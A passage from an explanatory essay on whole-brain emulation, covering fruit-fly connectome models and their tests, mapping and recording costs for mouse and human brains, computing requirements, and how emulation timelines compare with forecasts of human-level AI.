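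In a larger test, the team activated 106 types of neuron in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. That is 101 correct predictions, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were right. Over all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this test.

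Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibited feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both results, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Only the first group strongly activated the cell, both in the model and in recordings from flies, which couldn't have been predicted from those synapse counts alone.

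The single constant didn't need to be exact either. The predictions were still 85% accurate when Shiu and colleagues lowered it by 30%, and 88% accurate when they raised it by 30%. For these reflexes, the pattern of connections seems to matter more than their precise strengths.

But feeding and grooming are fairly simple reflexes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) also describes a simple model built from the fly's wiring, and its activity was best described by small, independent groups of neurons. If the real brain works that way, a model could be right about feeding and grooming but wrong about most of the rest of the brain.

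### Letting a task set the unknown values

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They sorted 45,669 neurons into 64 types, which left 734 values to estimate: a resting voltage and a response speed for each type, and a strength per synapse for each kind of connection between types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

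The team used gradient descent to find the 734 values. They showed the network video clips and adjusted the values until a small additional network could estimate from the neurons' activity how each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings from flies in training, so they could compare the trained neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies.

The team trained 50 models from different starting values and focused on the ten best. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median of the ten models predicted this preference correctly for all 32 cell types in which biologists had measured it. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells respond to movement in particular directions.

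Neither the wiring nor training on the task was enough alone. With the real wiring and random parameter values, the model neurons mostly had the right preference for light or dark, but their preferred directions were wrong. A network trained on the task but given only which cell types connect predicted the neurons' activity poorly.

The wiring and the task together still allowed several answers. In some of the 50 trained models, one type of T4 cell responded to upward motion, as it does in the fly. In others it responded to downward motion, or to no particular direction. All three groups did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group had the lowest error, but by less than half a percent, which is too small a difference to rely on. One measurement from a living fly would identify the correct group, and it would also show which models had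 the right values for two other cell types.

To find out when this method works, the researchers trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task. When each neuron had only 10% of the possible connections, the correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85, but at 80% it was 0.38. If the wiring diagram also included rough connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. This is encouraging for emulation, because real brains are sparsely connected and the number of synapses between two neurons gives some idea of how strong their connection is.

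However, the method requires someone to know what a circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades before anyone trained this model. Advocates of emulation hoped to do without such knowledge, so emulation loses some of its appeal when missing values are filled in this way.

### What maps of the nerve cord add

The ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of our spinal cord, controls its legs and wings, but the first whole-brain map didn't include it. Shiu and colleagues chose to model feeding partly for this reason, since the motor neurons for the proboscis are in the brain. Anyone modelling walking from the brain map alone has to guess what happens after a signal leaves the brain.

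*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps the brain and nerve cord together in one female fly, with about 160,000 neurons. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other by calculating how a signal would spread through the connections. They found that sensors in a body part are the main influence on its motor neurons, so a leg, for example, is controlled largely by its own feedback loops. The biologist Rachel Wilson, who worked on the map, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that these loops probably drive most actions.

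If she is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what makes a fly walk. But the mapmakers stress that their influence scores don't demonstrate working connections. The map also has gaps, since only 18% of the synapses have an identified cell on both sides.

Berg and colleagues' map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord covers more than 166,000 neurons. The final version appeared on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Within days, people were posting videos of the "fly brain" playing computer games. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one video, in which the fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

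### Eon Systems' embodied fly

The best-known attempt to put a model of a fly's brain in a body came in March 2026 from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but it claimed far less in its own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

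Eon combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons. For instance, sugar activates the sugar sensors, and dust activates touch sensors in the antennae. The brain model calculates its response, the software passes commands to the body, and the body moves until the next exchange. Eon says the 15-millisecond interval may be too long for some behaviours.

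The commands come from a few neurons. Two descending neurons (DNa01 and DNa02) control steering, another controls forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, many of which act in groups. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects the body.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Their developers had already trained them to imitate the way real flies walk. Eon compares this to predicting much of what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the lifelike walk in the video comes from the controllers and would look much the same with a different brain model. Eon also calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because activity in the visual neurons has little effect on what the fly does.

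So the video adds little evidence about the brain model beyond what Shiu and colleagues had already shown, that taste and touch activate roughly the right feeding and grooming neurons. Eon could have shown more by scrambling the brain's connections and checking whether the fly still reached the food, but its account includes no such comparison. The company says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

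### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues replied with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they put a worm's nervous system in a fly's body. They left the connections among the worm's 302 neurons unchanged and sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies.

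The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, which could learn to use the worm's activity whether or not that activity meant anything. Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a model is faithful to the animal.

Their method differed slightly from Eon's. According to The Transmitter, Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts of its fly, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections chosen by hand. On either account, the fly's walking relied on a trained part that isn't from the connectome, so Brunton's warning applies.

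The paper's reviewers thought its warning was important but found gaps in the experiment. Brunton and colleagues said a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they hadn't tried one. A worm's nervous system produces rhythms for wriggling, which might have helped with the rhythm of walking. One reviewer asked how anyone could have known the model was meaningless if its makers hadn't designed it that way. The video would have looked the same if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly.

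### Whether the real wiring helps

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison for a fly's connectome. Its model, FlyGM, is a neural network in which signals can travel only along the real connections of a fly's brain. FlyGM first learned to imitate a controller that could already walk, then improved through reinforcement learning.

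They gave the same training to a rewired version, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners, and to a completely random network of the same size. They also trained an ordinary neural network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table shows by how many degrees the simulated fly's direction differed from its target. The fly walked at 3 cm per second in every column of results except the first.

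| Network | Connection strengths | Straight, 2 cm per second | Straight | Turning at 4 radians per second | Turning at 7 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | From synapse counts | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring | All equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired | All equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random | All equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | Learned | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

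The main comparison for the fastest turn is 8.3 degrees for the real network against 13.6 for the other, but only the real network had strengths taken from synapse counts. With equal strengths in both, the real wiring still does better, at 11.0 degrees against 13.6. Equalizing the strengths therefore roughly halves the real network's advantage on that turn, but hardly changes it when the fly walks straight.

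This partly answers the question Brunton's reviewers raised. A scrambled brain can learn to make a fly's body walk, as she expected, but not as well as the real one. Something in the real wiring helps, but it might be a general feature rather than the exact connections. A fly's brain has matching left and right halves and organised routes from the senses to the motor neurons, and rewiring destroys both. Testing a rewired network that kept both features would show whether the exact connections matter.

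FlyGM is still not much like a fly. It has no nerve cord, so a trained network turns the brain's output directly into movements. It also treats glutamate as excitatory. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, and when they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in their model. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, so FlyGM probably has the wrong sign for many of its connections. When all its connections have equal strengths, none are inhibitory, yet it still walks. Training seems able to make up for large errors in the modeled biology, which is useful for building robots but makes it harder to tell whether the biology is right.

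### What a connectome leaves out

The table lists the main things a modeller can't read directly from a standard connectome, along with the choices made in the two 2024 fly models. Some of these gaps clearly affect the results.

| Missing information | How the models deal with it | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Shiu and colleagues use one value everywhere, Lappalainen and colleagues train one for each kind of connection | Rough strengths greatly improved predictions in densely connected artificial networks |
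| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Both infer it, mainly from the predicted or measured transmitter | Changing the sign of glutamate removed the effect of bitter tastes |
| Electrical properties of each neuron | Identical in one model, trained for each cell type in the other | With random values, the visual model got directions of motion wrong |
| Activity without any stimulus | Shiu and colleagues set it to zero | Their model missed the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory cell type |
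| Neuropeptides and other chemicals that adjust whole circuits | Both leave them out | Shiu's model failed on Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides |
| Gap junctions | Both leave them out | They play a part in the fly's motion circuit |
| Learning, hunger and other changes over time | Both leave them out | A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same taste |

The neuron Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which inhibits a third neuron that triggers feeding. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably silences the second neuron and so lets the third fire. The model assumes the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom changes nothing and the simulation doesn't reveal its role in feeding.

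The model predicted that silencing a cell type called Usnea wouldn't affect feeding, but in real flies it does. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. The error was probably due to the model leaving out neuropeptides, so a better map of synapses wouldn't have fixed it.

Not every molecule necessarily matters, since a model with one adjustable number did well on two reflexes despite all seven omissions. But neither reflex requires the fly to form new memories, and a model with fixed connections can't form them.

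### A test for an emulated fly

A convincing test of an emulation has to cover causes inside the brain as well as behaviour. Meeting the five requirements for a minimal emulation wouldn't be enough to pass, and neither would lifelike behaviour.

The builders would first have to fix every value in the model. A separate team would then choose neurons that had played no part in building it, and activate or silence them in living flies, singly and in combination. Before each experiment, the model would have to predict how other neurons and the body would respond. By contrast, if someone silenced DNa02 in Eon's simulated fly and the fly turned less, that would prove little, because the engineers had connected DNa02 to the steering themselves.

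The score would be meaningful only in comparison with others. The model should clearly beat a version with the same training but scrambled wiring, and also the simplest guess, which would have been right 87% of the time in Shiu's test of 106 cell types. No two flies respond identically, so at best the model could be expected to predict a fly's responses about as well as a second fly's responses would.

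The motor neurons would also have to drive simulated muscles directly, through the nerve cord, without a controller trained to walk. Testers could then try situations that nobody had used in training. For example, an insect that loses a leg soon changes the pattern of its steps, and a good emulation should do the same when its virtual body loses a leg.

Passing would show that the builders had emulated a typical fly. To count as an emulation of one particular fly, the model would also have to remember something only that fly had learned, which is the test Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. Zanichelli and colleagues say that recordings and a connectome from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Mapping the brain also kills the fly, so the team would have to finish all its experiments on that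 fly first, without knowing which results the model would later get wrong.

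## What it would take to emulate a mouse or human brain, and by when

Researchers began trying to model mammal brains long before anyone had a complete wiring diagram of a fly's.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, using an IBM supercomputer. He planned to start with a small piece of rat cortex and work up to whole brains. In a 2009 talk he said that a model of the human brain could be ready within ten years. By 2015 his team had a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The Swiss government paid for most of the project, which ended in 2024. It produced useful software and data, but no detailed working model of a whole mouse or human brain.

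Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as one of its largest research programmes. Its backers spoke of simulating a human brain within a decade, at a cost of more than €1 billion. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, about €400 million of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with chips that imitate spiking neurons, models meant to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and a shared collection of data and tools called EBRAINS. It did not produce the promised simulation of a human brain.

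Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project in 2014. They objected to how its leaders made decisions and to cuts in research on cognition, and many thought it was much too early to simulate a whole brain. A mediation committee agreed with much of this in 2015. The project then replaced its leadership and made shared research tools its main aim.

The critics' scientific objection was that nobody had enough data. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of the kinds of connection in Markram's piece of cortex, so his team filled in the rest using general rules. The model reproduced several findings from real tissue without further adjustment, which is evidence that the rules were reasonable. But a model of a whole brain would have required far more guesswork, and a faster computer couldn't have supplied the missing measurements.

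### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse could take up to 17 years, according to Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, January 2026). Twenty electron microscopes would run side by side for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. People would then have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion.

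Schons thinks new techniques could now produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost at least twice that, so both the imaging and the correcting would have to become much cheaper. Wellcome's total comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron, and Schons's to about $1.40. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. That fall took nearly forty years, and Schons's figure requires a further fall of about 70-fold almost immediately.

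He bases his estimate on three techniques. One is expansion microscopy, which enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. A light microscope normally blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for the thinnest parts of a neuron. Researchers soak preserved tissue in chemicals that form an absorbent gel, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel and add water to make it swell. When the tissue has swollen to twenty times its original width, a 50-nanometre fibre is 1,000 nanometres across and easy to see.

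Researchers can also stain particular molecules in the swollen tissue with antibodies, revealing chemistry that is mostly invisible to electron microscopes. The stains could help to identify silent synapses, for example. But tissue that swells twentyfold in each direction takes up 8,000 times the volume, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre becomes four litres of gel. Technicians have to cut the gel into blocks, and software has to match the neurons across every cut.

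Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, make neurons easier to tell apart. Neurons are packed so tightly that tracing software often confuses one thin fibre with its neighbour. E11 Bio uses viruses to carry genes for a random set of marker proteins into each neuron, and coloured antibodies then make each set look different. Twenty markers, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. That is far fewer than a mouse's 70 million neurons, but a neuron's barcode only has to differ from those of nearby neurons. If a fibre vanishes in a damaged patch of tissue, software can look for the same barcode on the other side.

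The third technique is automated proofreading. Tracing software tends to produce broken pieces of neurons, and Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, tries different ways of joining them and checks which results are shaped like real neurons. Schons reports that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour with very high accuracy. A mouse brain contains about 500 billion cubic micrometres, so proofreading one would take about 7.4 million hours. A thousand copies of the program could finish in ten months. But if a person had to check the results for each of those hours, wages at $20 an hour would come to about $150 million, more than Schons's whole budget.

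His estimate therefore depends on people having very little to check, and long neurons make that difficult. Some mouse neurons have branches that add up to more than 10 centimetres. If software made one mistake per centimetre on average, it would trace 10 centimetres without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts (e⁻¹⁰).

Nobody has yet used these techniques together on a whole mouse brain. The largest map of both wiring and activity in a mammal's brain, which the Allen Institute and its partners unveiled in April 2025, covers one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. In a summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues list a project to map ten cubic millimetres for $10 million or more. At that rate, the whole brain would cost at least $500 million. The same list places a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, so Schons seems to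 be relying on large savings from scale. Such savings are plausible, but the $100 million figure is best read as a target.

### From a mouse to a person

According to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. The table multiplies the mouse estimates by 3,000 to show what the same methods would cost for a human brain.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
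| Images (Wellcome) | 500 petabytes | 1.5 million petabytes |
| Time on electron microscopes (Wellcome) | 100 machine-years | 300,000 machine-years |
| Cost of imaging (Wellcome) | $200–300 million | $600–900 billion |
| Cost of proofreading (Wellcome) | $7–21 billion | $21–63 trillion |
| Cost of the whole map (Schons) | $100 million | $300 billion |

With the methods Wellcome considered, proofreading one human brain could cost more than half of what the world produces in a year. Even Schons's figure, scaled up to a human brain, is roughly what a large country spends on defence in a year.

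Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful. They use $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome and project that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. But they extrapolate mainly from small animals such as flies and fish. Human neurons are much larger and take longer to trace, so the projection probably underestimates the cost of a human map.

Emulating a human brain also raises problems that more funding wouldn't solve. Only living neurons can make marker proteins, so barcoding a human brain the way E11 Bio barcodes a mouse's would mean infecting a living person's whole brain with viruses. Mapping destroys the brain, so if researchers later learned that a molecule they hadn't stained was essential, they couldn't go back and look for it. That is a good reason to emulate several mice first, to find out what a scan must record.

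### Why recording lags behind mapping

Researchers can map dead brain tissue at any speed and divide it among as many microscopes as they can afford. To record activity, they have to measure a whole living brain at once, fast enough to time spikes that last about a millisecond. Brain tissue scatters light, so even good microscopes can resolve single cells only down to about a millimetre below the surface. Electrodes reach deeper but damage the tissue they pass through.

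Neural recording has improved a great deal since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could then follow a few hundred neurons at once and can now follow several thousand. Recording with calcium indicators has grown from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex. Voltage indicators, which are faster, can show single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons.

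A million neurons is 1.4% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their summary that data collection has grown roughly fivefold a decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording all of a mouse's neurons would take another 26 years, and recording all of a person's would take about 70. In their full report, they give a faster recent pace, about a hundredfold since 2008, which would cut these times to 16 and 42 years. Neither trend is likely to continue that long, because there are physical limits on light and electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings from large brains will stay incomplete for the foreseeable future, and that modellers will have to work out what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

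The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang that also treats measurement as the fundamental limit on how faithful a copy can be. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the reviewers expect models of individual people to combine full detail from electron microscopy of small samples, statistics on typical connections elsewhere, and MRI scans of the large-scale anatomy of the person's own brain.

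Such a model might be very useful in medicine, but it would probably fail Sandberg and Bostrom's memory test. Most of its synapses would be typical ones instead of the person's own, and most neuroscientists think memories are stored in the strengths of a person's synapses.

### How much computing a brain needs

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right program, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. One of his methods is to count signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to handle each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

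The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is above most of Carlsmith's range. But his estimates are for the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks. An emulation also has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, which could take much more.

Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits for emulating large brains are memory and the links between chips. A rough calculation illustrates the memory limit. Suppose a person has 86 billion neurons with 3,000 to 6,000 synapses each, or 260 to 520 trillion synapses in total. If each synapse receives one spike a second and processing a spike takes 10 FLOP, the model needs at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which fewer than a hundred Nvidia H100 chips could supply. But if the computer stores eight bytes per synapse, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for a model of individual spiking neurons, it needs 2 to 4 petabytes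 of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take 26,000 to 52,000 chips.

Those chips also have to keep exchanging spikes. If the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the chips must share results 10,000 times for every second of brain activity. At the speed of a real brain, each step can take 100 microseconds. At a hundred times that speed, each step can take only one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross a fast network. Hanson's emulated workers, who think far faster than people, would therefore need very different hardware.

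### Brain-sized simulations

Several teams have already run models with as many neurons as a mammal's brain or cortex. Schons describes a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University in China modeled 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed, which would have taken some ten hours. To make the model fit, the researchers gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They had no map of the connections, so they extrapolated them from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan's finest detail was vastly larger than a cell.

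In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. It was much smaller than Fudan's model but far more detailed, because each neuron had many compartments with realistic electrical behaviour. Its wiring came from statistics about typical mice, and it didn't include learning or the chemicals that adjust whole circuits.

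JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, can run simpler neurons in much greater numbers. Late in 2025, researchers there showed that their software could scale to about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cortex, though they didn't have a human connectome to put into it.

These are real engineering achievements, and anyone who wants to emulate a brain will need software like this. But a model with the right number of neurons and mostly invented connections can't be relied on to show what particular neurons in a real brain would do. Fudan's model has over 600,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's model of the fly, yet it was Shiu's that predicted the behavior of particular neurons, usually correctly. The Human Brain Project's critics complained about missing data in 2014, and the largest simulations still don't have enough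 of it.

### Stanford's digital twin

Other researchers train AI models to predict a brain's activity without copying its neurons. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one such "twin", a network trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex to predict how neurons there respond to new images.

Stanford University announced a human version in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people (about 140 hours each). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount. Nine days after the launch, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethical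 approval to recruit participants.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a project that will use two kinds of scanner. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen to within about a millimetre, but these changes take seconds. Magnetoencephalography measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce, which lets it time brain activity to the millisecond but not locate it precisely. The institute proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with the participants' behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than the scans do. It hopes the detail will rival that of recordings from inside the brain.

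This hypothesis is bold because a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and many patterns of activity produce the same total. If two neurons fire ten spikes a second between them, each might fire five, or one might fire all ten. The model would have to learn from other evidence which pattern is more likely. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

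The Transmitter reported that it is unclear whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful. Neuroscientists disagree about this whole class of model. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Brunton, who built the digital sphinx, and Mineault debate whether a model that predicts brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. In The Brown Daily Herald (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objected that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." An essay in The Transmitter raised the related concern that models with so many parameters may never yield an explanation as compact as Newton's laws.

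Pavlick's objection matters less to someone who only wants a working copy of the brain, since advocates of emulation never promised to explain it. For them, the problem is that Stanford's model would be a simulation, not an emulation, so it might fail in situations unlike those in its training data. The team does plan to test the model in conditions left out of training and compare it with simpler models. The team also wants to predict what happens when someone disturbs the brain's activity, which is much harder than predicting scans of people watching videos.

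### Emulation and AI forecasts compared

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that researchers could fully emulate a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. Schons also thinks one is likely within a few decades. If "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years, a human emulation would arrive between 2046 and 2066.

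These dates are much vaguer than they look. Neither source gives a probability for them, and both come from people close to the field, as did Markram's ten-year forecast. The dates also depend on money that nobody has promised. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They think a human project would need an international coalition spending $10 billion or more, and that this is about a decade away at the earliest.

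Forecasts of human-level AI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year before had given 2060. The updated version of Cotra's forecast pointed to 2030. The 2047 date is near the start of the range for emulation, and the 2030 date is at least 16 years before it. These dates are uncertain too, because the survey is already old and "human-level" has no agreed definition.

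Emulation would come first only if AI progress stalled for a long time or emulation received far more money. The second is conceivable, since companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, as much as a human connectome might cost. But they spend it because they expect to sell what they build within a few years, and they couldn't sell a partly finished connectome.

### Whether a late emulation would matter for AI

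Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that emulation would be a safer route. An emulation of a trustworthy person would start with human values, and many copies of that person could supervise AI systems or do safety research. Schons began studying emulation partly for this reason, but he writes that the speed of AI development has made him less sure of the idea.

Timing is the main problem, and cost makes it worse. Running the emulation on 26,000 to 52,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would cost $52,000 to $104,000 an hour. A highly paid professional at $200 an hour would cost less than half a percent of that. If computing continues to get ten times cheaper every 6.7 years, the emulation's hourly cost would fall to the professional's wage in 16 to 18 years. The cost could fall that far before anyone has a human brain emulation to run. But cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper,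 and AI developers can choose designs that suit the chips, whereas an emulation has to keep the brain's design.

An emulation might also be less trustworthy than the person it came from. To keep learning, it would need the brain's rules for changing synapses, which depend on a lot of chemistry. Small amounts of alcohol, a few nights without sleep or a common medicine can change a person's judgment or mood, and a small error in the rules could permanently do the same to an emulation. Testers might need months of simulated life to notice the change.

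These arguments count against relying on emulation to make AI safe, but a faithful model of a mouse's brain could still help researchers understand diseases and test drugs, even if AI had long since overtaken people.

### Whether AI could change the order

AI already speeds up the most expensive part of mapping, and better AI could help design experiments and fit models to recordings. According to Wellcome's figures, imaging would take about five of the project's 17 years. Even if AI made all the other work instantaneous, imaging would still take those five years, though using a hundred microscopes instead of twenty could cut that to one.

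Other delays are harder to shorten. Gels need days to set and swell. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. An animal has to go through its training in real time before anyone can test whether its emulation remembers what the animal learned. Researchers would also want to succeed with a mouse before they destroyed a human brain, so many of these steps have to happen one after another. Even with AI that could do all the thinking, a human emulation would probably take at least a year, and several years if early attempts failed.

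An AI able to do nearly all the research for a brain emulation would already be at or close to human level, so emulation would still come after human-level AI. Emulation could come first only if narrower systems, such as programs that trace neurons, helped with the research while progress towards general AI was slow or had stopped.

Governments could in principle create that situation by halting work on more general AI while funding emulation. The halt would have to last until researchers had emulated a mouse brain, scanned a human brain and checked the result, which could take decades without AI to do most of the work.
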